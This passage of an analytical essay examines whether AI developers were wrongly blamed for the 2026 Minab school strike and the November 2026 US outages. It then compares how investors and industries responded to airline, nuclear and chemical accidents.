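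They had good reason to ask, just as the police in Spring had good reason to suspect Autopilot. The military was using AI to plan strikes very quickly and would not explain this one. But nobody had produced evidence that Claude had handled any information about the school.

### The old entry and the missed note

The first detailed account of the mistake appeared on 11 March. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had passed Central Command a code that labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used this outdated information to create the strike coordinates. Several agencies were supposed to check such information against recent satellite images, which would have shown a sports field, three public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. Investigators had considered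 whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Officials said this was unlikely and described the mistake as a common human error in wartime.

The same day, a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the site had probably been on a target list for years. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported the warning. It also cited another source who said the military had identified the building as a factory, so even people close to the strike did not agree on what the planners thought they were hitting.

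The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed the school in 2019 and flagged the changes at the site, using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

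Others reportedly knew that the target information in general was out of date. In July, CNN's sources said analysts had been unable to update all of it before the war, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources said senior commanders had ignored warnings out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts had also stopped work on updating the list of schools, hospitals and other places that the military must not hit.

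Almost all of these sources were anonymous, and some had motives of their own. The Pentagon was planning to expand its use of Maven, which gave officials a reason to say the technology had worked. But it was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and would have gained from blaming Claude. Officials' statements clearing Claude are therefore more believable than their statements clearing Maven.

Albergotti goes further than the evidence in writing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because an internet search could have found the school. That is true of a system asked to search, but a language model summarising an outdated database entry will usually repeat the outdated information.

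### Findings that the Pentagon has kept back

Investigators from outside Central Command gave it their findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing the Pentagon to publish the findings. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that it had killed ten civilians with a missile in Kabul.

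By mid-October the Pentagon had still published nothing about Minab. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon appears not to have released the report since.

The Bloomberg story also complicates the accounts from March. The report is said to blame an overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery. Crust News is a small outlet hostile to the administration, and its summary doesn't make clear which AI system the investigators meant or what the staff relied on it to do. "Overreliance" is mainly a criticism of the people who used the software. The military, as deployer, would be negligent if officers trusted a machine to check what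 they should have checked themselves. Overreliance would count against a developer only if the developer had oversold the system or left out a reasonable warning.

Several missing facts would settle most of this. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed an entry already on the list. It is also unclear whether Claude processed anything about Minab, and whether the software showed officers how old the information was. If Claude had no part in the choice, blaming Anthropic is like blaming Halden for farm waste in the reservoir. If Claude passed on a false entry that officers then failed to check, it was involved, but the people who kept the database and approved the strike were still mainly at fault.

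The case against the military is much stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that leaving the target information out of date was worse than negligence. American diplomats rejected the mission's report as unreliable.

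### Whether speed kept anyone from checking

Some critics accept that people made the error but still think that AI mattered. They argue that human approval becomes a formality when a system produces targets faster than officers can examine them. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that officers will trust whatever the machine shows them. Three people familiar with the military's vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the campaign was so fast and large. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* summarises a similar argument from a Guardian essay, that the fault lay with the combination of a neglected database and targeting software built for speed, not with Claude.

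Whether analysts could have checked every target depends on how long each check takes, as some invented figures show. Suppose that comparing one target with recent satellite images takes half an hour. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, or about two days for 21 analysts working 12-hour shifts. If a proper check takes a whole shift, finishing in two days would require 500 analysts. The intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each of the military's commands, so they could probably have looked quickly at every target but may not have had enough people to review each one thoroughly. A quick look might have been enough in Minab, where the playground was visible from above.

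Speed could also have affected how many people died, whatever caused the error. Iranian state media announced nationwide school closures at 10:15 that morning, roughly an hour before the missiles hit. If slower planning had delayed the strike by a day, the building would probably have been empty. Maven's speed might then be a but-for cause of the deaths, even though nobody could call Palantir careless for not foreseeing when Iran would close its schools.

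Old data can also lead to deadly strikes when no AI is involved. In 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps, and an American airstrike killed three people. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the staff had too much to do. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as Central Command seems to have trusted the Defense Intelligence Agency.

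A reasonable developer of targeting software would have prepared for this kind of failure because it was so well known. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, says he has warned since its early days that the biggest challenge is feeding it current and accurate data. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo writes that such platforms have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had these functions and the military had not set them up properly, the military was at fault, but if Maven lacked them, Palantir may have been. Bo considers Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause.

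### How two databases recorded the cause

Researchers and policymakers use incident databases to count the harm that AI does, so an incident can be counted as AI harm even when its cause is disputed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor in which software collects news articles, sorts them into events and writes the descriptions. The summary in its entry *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* attributes a fatal targeting error to "a US military AI system, reportedly Claude". The word "reportedly" applies only to which system was involved, and the summary presents it as fact that AI caused the error.

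The volunteer-run AI Incident Database, which has human editors, describes the strike more carefully. Its title for *Incident 1492* describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" system as "reportedly implicated" in the strike.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Description written by | Software | A human editor |
| AI's part in the strike | Caused the targeting error | Reportedly implicated |
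| Deaths | 165–180 | At least 150 |
| Software's classification | A hazard that has not yet done harm | AI as the main cause |
| Articles listed | Six, all in Italian | Two, from The Washington Post and The Guardian |

The OECD entry lists death as the type of harm, yet classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred. Five of the six articles behind the entry are about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon or about military AI in general, and only one is described as blaming Claude for deaths at a school. The contradiction seems to have arisen because the software treated all six as a single event, taking the summary from that one article and the classification from the others. All six appeared on 18 or 19 March, a week after The New York Times had reported that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. The page carries a notice that its contents do not represent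 the OECD's official views, but a researcher who downloads the data may never see the notice.

The other database has some of the same problem despite human editing. Its editor also attached labels chosen by software, which list AI as the main cause and classify the strike under a lack of capability or robustness. One of the two articles listed below the labels is headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". Anyone who counts incidents by label would record the deaths as an AI failure, although the description above the labels does not present them as one.

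### What people came to think of the companies

None of these reports measured how many people believed that Claude had chosen the school, or whether those who did thought less of Anthropic or Palantir. Both companies declined to comment to The Washington Post. A poll taken that month would have been hard to interpret because some people admired Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms and others resented it, and either feeling could have hidden the effect of the strike. Anthropic lost its military work, but Trump had ordered this before the missiles hit.

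## The US computer outages of November 2026

In November 2026, more than eight months after the Minab strike, a series of computer failures hit the United States, and this time pollsters asked the public what it suspected. Microsoft's email failed for almost a day, the government grounded flights nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble making payments. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that people online immediately blamed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

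### What failed, and the causes given

The table lists the main failures between 11 and 17 November, with the cause that the operator or an official gave for each. Most of these explanations appear in Walker's article and in Lichtenberg's *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online, for nearly 24 hours | A bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
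| 13 November | Air traffic control networks, stopping departures for almost five hours | A flood of data that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments, for hours | A software bug, which an FBI official linked to a release that day |
| 16 November | United Airlines' departures, briefly | A technology problem |
| That week | Systems at the National Security Agency (NSA) | The rush to patch security flaws |

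*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) also names Apple and the business software company Workday, but gives no specific cause for either company's outage. Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo also complained on 16 November about delays in transactions involving Chase.

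The grounding of flights did the most damage. At about 3:30 pm on Friday 13 November, network problems spread to 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, found that devices on its network were attempting roughly 1,000 connections every four to five seconds. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that early findings pointed to two sites, one in Amarillo, Texas, and the other in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

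On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) gave a fuller explanation. Two types of router on the network were incompatible, and moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse.

### AI, an attack or hurried repairs

No public evidence shows that an AI system directly caused any of these failures. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved in its outage. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a problem decades older than AI-written code. In a cascading failure, one part breaks and its work shifts to others, which then become overloaded and fail too. Microsoft's servers became overloaded in this way during recovery.

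Some doubt remains about whether AI contributed to the outages at Microsoft and Chase, because a company can find a bug without revealing whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI has greatly sped up programming, and Walker notes that the people who review new code may struggle to keep up. If an AI wrote one of the bugs, the AI's developer would have helped to cause the outage, but Microsoft or Chase would still have been responsible for testing the code before using it.

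There is no evidence of an attack either. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Clayton both said they had seen no sign of one. The FAA, Microsoft and Chase each said the same of their own failures. But Sabin reports that Senator Josh Hawley said only an extraordinary coincidence could explain so many unconnected outages.

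It may have been a fairly ordinary coincidence. Downdetector, a site that collects reports of service problems, recorded three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, when five would be typical. If outages happen independently at that typical rate, an average week has 5 × 7/30 = 1.17 of them. The chance of three or more in a given week is then

1 − e^(−1.17) × (1 + 1.17 + 1.17²/2) = 0.11,

so such a week should come about six times a year. This one did affect unusually many people. Users sent Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports, the highest weekly total in a year. The count of major outages may also leave out government systems, and a national ground stop is certainly rare.

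The rush to patch flaws is a better-supported explanation, but mainly for one outage. AI models can now find software flaws very quickly, so companies and agencies are hurrying to fix them before hackers exploit them. Senator Mark Warner said that this puts "tremendous strain" on systems that weren't built for so much change. Walker writes that most of the outages had been attributed to patching, but the explanations for individual outages don't support this. Microsoft's bug dated from July. L3Harris was replacing copper lines because they had become hard to maintain, and Chase's release could have contained any kind of change. Of the outages in the table, only the NSA's has an official explanation that mentions patching.

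Even in the NSA's case, it is hard to say what an AI developer did wrong. The flaws were already in the software, and a defender who learns of them first can fix them. A developer might be negligent if it gave software makers no time to prepare before releasing a model that finds flaws, but an outage at the NSA does not show how the developer released its model.

AI could also have contributed through the decisions of companies that use it. Companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems, according to Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University whom Kitson quotes, and AI is replacing some of those workers. A deployer that dismisses the only people who understand its servers has been careless, whatever the quality of the AI.

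### The system that people suspected first

When the FAA stopped flights, many people assumed that its new AI system, SMART, was responsible. The FAA had unveiled the $875 million system, from the startup Air Space Intelligence, in September. In October, House Democrats asked for an audit. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), they warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information" and that air traffic staff had received little training. On 10 November, the FAA published a fact sheet about the national rollout.

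People had some reason to suspect SMART on the Friday evening, but its role made it an unlikely cause. It analyses weather, schedules and other data at one office near Washington, and staff there send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers. Bad recommendations could delay flights, but they would not obviously cut off radar feeds.

Officials explained the failure quickly. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the same Friday that nothing linked SMART to it. By Saturday, officials were blaming equipment that L3Harris had been updating at a remote site, Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. By comparison, the first official evidence against the police account of the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, took more than three weeks to appear.

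On the Monday, however, Mullin himself blamed AI for the week's outages. "I believe that it's the SI," he told Fox News, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". He was passing on the theory of a technology industry contact, whom he would not name, that programs which write code and repair themselves might be overwhelming systems that can't keep up. In the same interview Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that there had been no cyberattack, and called the incidents "all individually unrelated", which is hard to reconcile with the theory because outages caused by the same kind of AI would be related.

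Others then gave Mullin's remark more authority than it deserved. Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article under a headline claiming that the White House was starting to admit that "rogue AI" was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets, although the article reported no evidence of this. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that Mullin had finally acknowledged AI's possible part in many of the outages. He told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He may be right about their candour, but his post and the headline added no evidence to what one unnamed person had told Mullin.

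Achen and Bartels argued that politicians can lose votes over public accusations. But Mullin named no company, so it is unclear which developer, if any, his remark would have hurt.

### How the rumours grew

Speculation about an attack began before the flights stopped. IBTimes UK's *Is Microsoft Outlook Outage a Cyberattack?* (2026) reported the speculation on 12 November, while Microsoft's engineers were still investigating the failure.

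PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, later analysed posts about six of the outages and shared its results with Sabin. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, when the outage had lasted more than 12 hours. By then, almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Sabin concludes that conspiracy theories had more opportunity to spread the longer an outage continued without a clear explanation. This is plausible, but people also post more about a failure as it continues and affects more of them. A better test would compare Microsoft's outage with one of similar length that the operator had explained immediately.

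Suspected bots, or automated accounts, wrote about 30 per cent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories, and accounts that did not look automated wrote the rest. Bots were also common in ordinary posts about the outages. In the case of Workday, they wrote 34 per cent of conspiracy posts and 27 per cent of the others. PeakMetrics believes that most of the bots were trying to manipulate what the platforms recommend, so bots may still have made the rumours more visible.

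The most popular theory was that the outages were connected. More than half of the posts about Chase linked its trouble to other failures, and a fake statement attributed to the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, encouraged talk of North Korean and Russian hackers. PeakMetrics' figures combine all such theories, so they don't show how many people blamed AI or an AI company.

### What the polls asked

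YouGov's *Which comes closer to your view about the technology outages* (2026) asked on 19 November about outages that had affected "companies and government agencies in the U.S. this month". The question does not mention AI, so the answers would show blame for AI only if one of the answer options mentioned it.

YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often than usual lately* (2026) reports a second poll, conducted for The Economist from 20 to 23 November. Downdetector's figures show more complaints than usual in one week, but not more major outages over the month. The poll also found that 65 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about "major cyberattacks on computer systems in the U.S.", including 27 per cent who were very worried, though people can worry about future attacks without believing that one has just happened.

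Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* comes closer to measuring what people thought had caused the outages. The firm surveyed 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. Of these, 46 per cent thought the problems were "part of a coordinated cyber-attack on U.S. infrastructure", 28 per cent thought they were "just a coincidence", and 26 per cent were not sure. These figures add up to 100, so a voter who suspected an AI system, or hurried patching, had no answer that fitted. The 46 per cent figure measures belief in an attack, for which there was no evidence, rather than blame for AI developers.

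Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* reports that Democrats (48 per cent), Republicans (46) and unaffiliated voters (43) were about equally likely to suspect an attack. If the three groups were of similar size, the margin of error for each would be about 5 points, so these differences could be sampling error. After Hurricane Katrina, people who saw officials' party labels tended to blame those from the other party, but Rasmussen's question gave respondents no party to blame.

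### Whether distrust filled the gap

People may have suspected AI so quickly because they fill gaps in the facts with distrust they already have. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27 per cent of American adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent. However, the trust question was about businesses that use AI, most of which are deployers, so the answers reflect how people felt about a hospital or a bank with a chatbot at least as much as how they felt about the company that built the model.

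Suspicion of a cyberattack seems to be distinct from distrust of AI, since the groups that trusted AI least were not the most suspicious. Gallup found the least trust among adults under 30, at 20 per cent, but Rasmussen found that people aged 50 to 64 were the most likely to suspect an attack. Republicans trusted businesses with AI more than other political groups did, but suspected an attack about as often. Testing this properly would require asking the same people how much they trust AI companies and whether they blame those companies for the outages.

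The experiments on automated cars offer weak, indirect support for the idea that distrust matters most where facts are scarce. Trust hardly affected blame when people knew the details of a crash, and people who lacked the details blamed automated cars more than human drivers. However, the two results come from studies that differed in other ways.

In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, the technology writer Faine Greenwood (2026) argues that the suspicion was mistaken but fair. Greenwood expects many people to keep believing that AI grounded the flights, whatever evidence appears, and blames technology companies for this because they spent years telling the public that AI was immensely powerful and dangerous. Those claims are a good reason to take the possibility of an AI failure seriously, but a weaker reason to suspect Air Space Intelligence in particular, because a startup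 should not be blamed for what much larger companies said.

Distrust earned by past conduct is a reasonable starting point, provided that it changes as evidence arrives. Suppose that on the Friday evening a stranded passenger thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI caused the ground stop. The next day, officials blame the network equipment. The passenger thinks officials would do so 90 per cent of the time if it were true, and 50 per cent of the time if AI were the cause and they wanted to protect their new system. The probability that AI was the cause becomes

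(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 ÷ 0.78 = 0.19.

The denial justifies only this modest change because the people making it had something to gain from blaming old equipment. The FAA had just introduced SMART, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion for air traffic control and airports.

The later dispute between the suppliers is much better evidence. L3Harris pointed to incompatible routers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary Juniper made the device that L3Harris had installed in Arkansas, replied that the device had worked "exactly as it was configured", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. Both companies would have benefited from blaming another firm's AI system, but neither did. If the passenger thinks there was a 5 per cent chance that neither would blame AI had it been the cause, and a 90 per cent chance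 otherwise, the probability that AI was the cause falls from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent. Anyone who still puts it at 30 per cent is ignoring this evidence, however good their original reasons for distrust.

It is less clear whether anyone was negligent. L3Harris says years of testing had not revealed the incompatibility. Duffy complained that the company had been too slow to find and contain the problem, while the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, took full responsibility. On 1 December Bedford told a House panel that a contractor had inadvertently set off the ground stop while trying to fix a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

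Hanson adds that a similar failure delayed 820 flights in 2009. Investigators traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became L3Harris. The company therefore knew that one misconfigured router could disrupt air traffic, and a reasonable contractor would have watched closely for this problem. But people who believe that SMART grounded the flights are unlikely to ask how well L3Harris monitored its network, so if the contractor was careless, it could escape some of the blame.

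## How accidents change the fortunes of airlines, nuclear plants and chemical firms

The polls after the November outages recorded what people suspected, but the answers don't measure what suspicion costs a company. Decades of evidence on that are available from older hazardous industries, much of it in share prices. Investors lose money if they mistake bad luck for carelessness, so they have a stronger reason than voters to tell the two apart.

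Researchers measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares a company's shares after an accident with what the rest of the market would have predicted. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b describe how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose that a is zero and b is 1.2 for some airline. If its shares fall 3 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent, the market accounts for 1.2 points of the fall, and the abnormal return is −1.8 per cent.

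### Crashes with and without pilot error

In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney applied this method to 56 airline accidents between 1964 and 1987. They attributed 34 to pilot error and classed the airline as not at fault in the other 22. After a crash caused by pilot error, the airline's shares fell about 1.6 per cent in one day and 2.3 per cent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the other accidents, the fall was about half as large, but the estimate was very imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market does not penalise an airline for an accident that was not its pilots' fault.

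The results suggest that investors respond to fault, but 22 accidents are too few to show that blameless airlines avoid losses. The estimate for those airlines is imprecise and may miss a real loss, and a statistical test could not rule out that investors reacted in the same way whether or not the airline was at fault.

Higher insurance premiums account for part of the loss, because insurers pay most of the direct costs of a crash and then raise their prices. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that, over the five years after an accident that was its fault, an airline paid extra liability premiums totalling about 90 per cent of its annual premium before the crash. With higher premiums for insuring the aircraft themselves, the increase came to about $10 million, or a third to a half of the fall in the shares' value.

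A share price reflects investors' forecasts of profits, including their guesses about how insurers, courts, regulators and passengers will behave. If passengers tended to abandon airlines after accidents the airlines did not cause, those airlines' shares would fall even if investors judged them fairly.

Airlines seem to lose few passengers after a fatal accident. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) looked for a drop in demand after such accidents, since airlines can't insure against losing customers. They found almost none before 1978, while the government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, the airlines involved lost an average of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, but this estimate was barely statistically significant.

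Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that the airlines' shares lost about 1.3 per cent on the first trading day and $12 million over two days, in 1990 dollars. If preventing a death is worth, for illustration, $2 million, a crash that kills 100 people costs society $200 million. Investors may punish the right airlines, but far too lightly to make safety profitable.

Passengers might keep flying after a crash for two opposite reasons. Travellers who already have a good idea of an airline's safety should not change their minds over one crash, because even a careful airline will occasionally have one. But travellers who can't judge safety at all, or don't know what aircraft they are boarding, would also keep flying. The studies of demand therefore can't show whether the market works well or hardly at all.

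Later research has not settled how much fault matters. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a manufacturer's shares fell by nearly half a per cent after a typical accident. If the manufacturer was possibly at fault, they kept drifting down for weeks. If not, the initial fall was smaller and the shares recovered, eventually doing better than expected given the overall market. Investors seem to have judged quickly whether the manufacturer might be at fault, although the circumstances were often still unclear.

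Other event studies have found that a fatal crash hurts the airline, whatever the cause, but not the manufacturer. *Turbulence Ahead?*, a master's thesis (Businskyte, 2025), found no significant average investor reaction to accidents around the world between 2015 and 2025. But an average over all accidents could hide a penalty for careless airlines if investors ignore accidents that did not involve carelessness.

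In January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with an army helicopter near Washington. According to Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025), the next day's dip in American's shares was in line with the average fall of about 2.8 per cent found in a study of 138 earlier accidents. The investigation had barely begun, so investors could react only to the chance that the airline was at fault.

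Some researchers doubt that share-price movements after accidents encourage safety at all. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large swings in airline shares but attributed them to short-term trading. A manager who expects the price to recover within weeks has little reason to spend more on maintenance.

### The grounding of the DC-10

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Within four trading days McDonnell Douglas, which made the aircraft, had lost about 10 per cent of its market value, or roughly $100 million. It lost another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded every DC-10 in the country.

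Evidence then emerged that poor maintenance was the likely cause, and the shares recovered some of their losses. How much they recovered is disputed. Andrew Chalk (1986) estimated that McDonnell Douglas was still down by 14 to 22 per cent at various dates in July. When Gordon Karels (1989) tried to reproduce this result, his estimates ranged from a 1 per cent gain to a 21 per cent loss, and none was statistically significant.

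The grounding also hurt airlines that had not had a crash. American's shares fell 5.3 per cent, and those of other airlines that flew DC-10s fell 2.9 per cent. Shares in airlines without DC-10s did not fall, so investors marked down the companies with grounded aircraft rather than airlines in general.

The DC-10 is a poor example of how reputation affects a manufacturer, because the FAA's grounding order caused much of the damage. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989 and the FAA did not ground the fleet, McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market, even though early reports criticised the design of the aircraft's hydraulics. A third of passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks, but eight weeks after the crash bookings were within 10 per cent of their old level.

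### Three Mile Island and the other utilities

Spillover can reach companies that don't use the same equipment. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite research in which one drug company's recall cut the value of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Investors evidently thought that harm from things like new regulation or general distrust would outweigh any benefit to rivals from winning the recalling company's customers.

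After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, shares in American electric utilities lost value as a group, according to a 1983 study by Hill and Schneeweis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered changes to equipment and training at plants across the country, and by 2008 it had still not approved a new plant. The accident can't fully explain the lack of approvals, because utilities had begun to cancel reactors before 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

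Some of this was deserved. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never told about it. The industry's failure to pass on the warning gave the public a reason to worry about every plant.

In December 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share what each plant learned. Its founding chairman explained the motive: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

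The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of engineers to inspect and grade plants. Other utilities' chief executives learn the grades, which embarrasses those who did poorly. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only INPO members and considers their grades when setting premiums, so a utility with a poor grade pays more even if its plant never has an accident.

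INPO's strongest threat against a plant is to involve the regulator, the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that by 2000 INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years, so INPO may not deserve all the credit.

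### Bhopal and the other chemical companies

On 3 December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers in the United States became reluctant to cover other companies' chemical operations, including some that posed no danger to the public. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

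Chemical executives concluded, as the utilities had, that a company with an excellent record would still suffer for a rival's accident. In the late 1980s their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

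Barnett and King measured how much chemical accidents cost companies other than the one responsible. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents that each injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. The company responsible for an accident lost about 1 per cent of its value over five days. The table shows the estimated loss to other firms with operations in the same branch of the industry after an average accident.

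| Period | Loss to other firms |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

In the late 1980s, an ordinary accident hurt the neighbours about as much as an average accident hurt the company that had it. But only about 4 per cent of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the low figure for those years is based on very few accidents.

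Damage to other companies fell after 1989 because accidents at member companies now harmed them less. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. Barnett and King compare the programme to a wall that contains a company's own trouble rather than keeping out a neighbour's. This makes it odd that anyone joined, since non-members got the same protection without paying for it.

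Barnett and King tested whether the decline came from fading memories of Bhopal by adding the number of days since the disaster to their model, and it made no significant difference. They think communication caused the decline. Responsible Care's code on community relations required companies to tell their plants' neighbours about hazards, and companies gave thousands of plant tours. If people already knew the dangers, they would learn little new from an accident.

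However, Barnett and King did not measure how much companies communicated, and another test found many of them far from open. In 1992 a campaign organisation telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. When the organisation repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

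### Whether members became safer

Spillover could also have shrunk because the companies really improved. King and Lenox tested this with government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business.

The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same business, and they did not improve faster afterwards. One set of estimates suggested that they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. Both members and non-members became cleaner over the period, as the whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half.

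An accident had prompted the programme, so its effect on accidents matters as well as its effect on emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. The larger estimate assumes that regulators' pressure over pollution affected accidents only by pushing firms to join. That is doubtful, because a company under scrutiny for its emissions might well also make repairs that prevent accidents.

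The same two economists, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), found the opposite effect on pollution in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. A possible explanation for both results is that preventing explosions pays even without a code, because an explosion injures a company's own workers, stops its production and reaches the newspapers. Steady emissions cost the company much less, and membership may have reassured people who would otherwise have pressed for cuts.

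If members did have fewer accidents, investors had a better reason than plant tours to stay calm about the industry. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still credits the programme for its members' safety record. It reports that their employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall, but the comparison does not show how much of the gap existed before those companies joined.

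### Why one scheme had force

Both industries acted from the same fear, yet only the utilities built a scheme that could make a member do something expensive.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in its first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged a plant | Visiting inspectors | The company itself, with some peer review from 1996 |
| What the rules covered | How well the plant operated | Management practices, with no required results |
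| What a laggard risked | Dearer insurance, and a report to a regulator that could close the plant | Embarrassment and offers of help |

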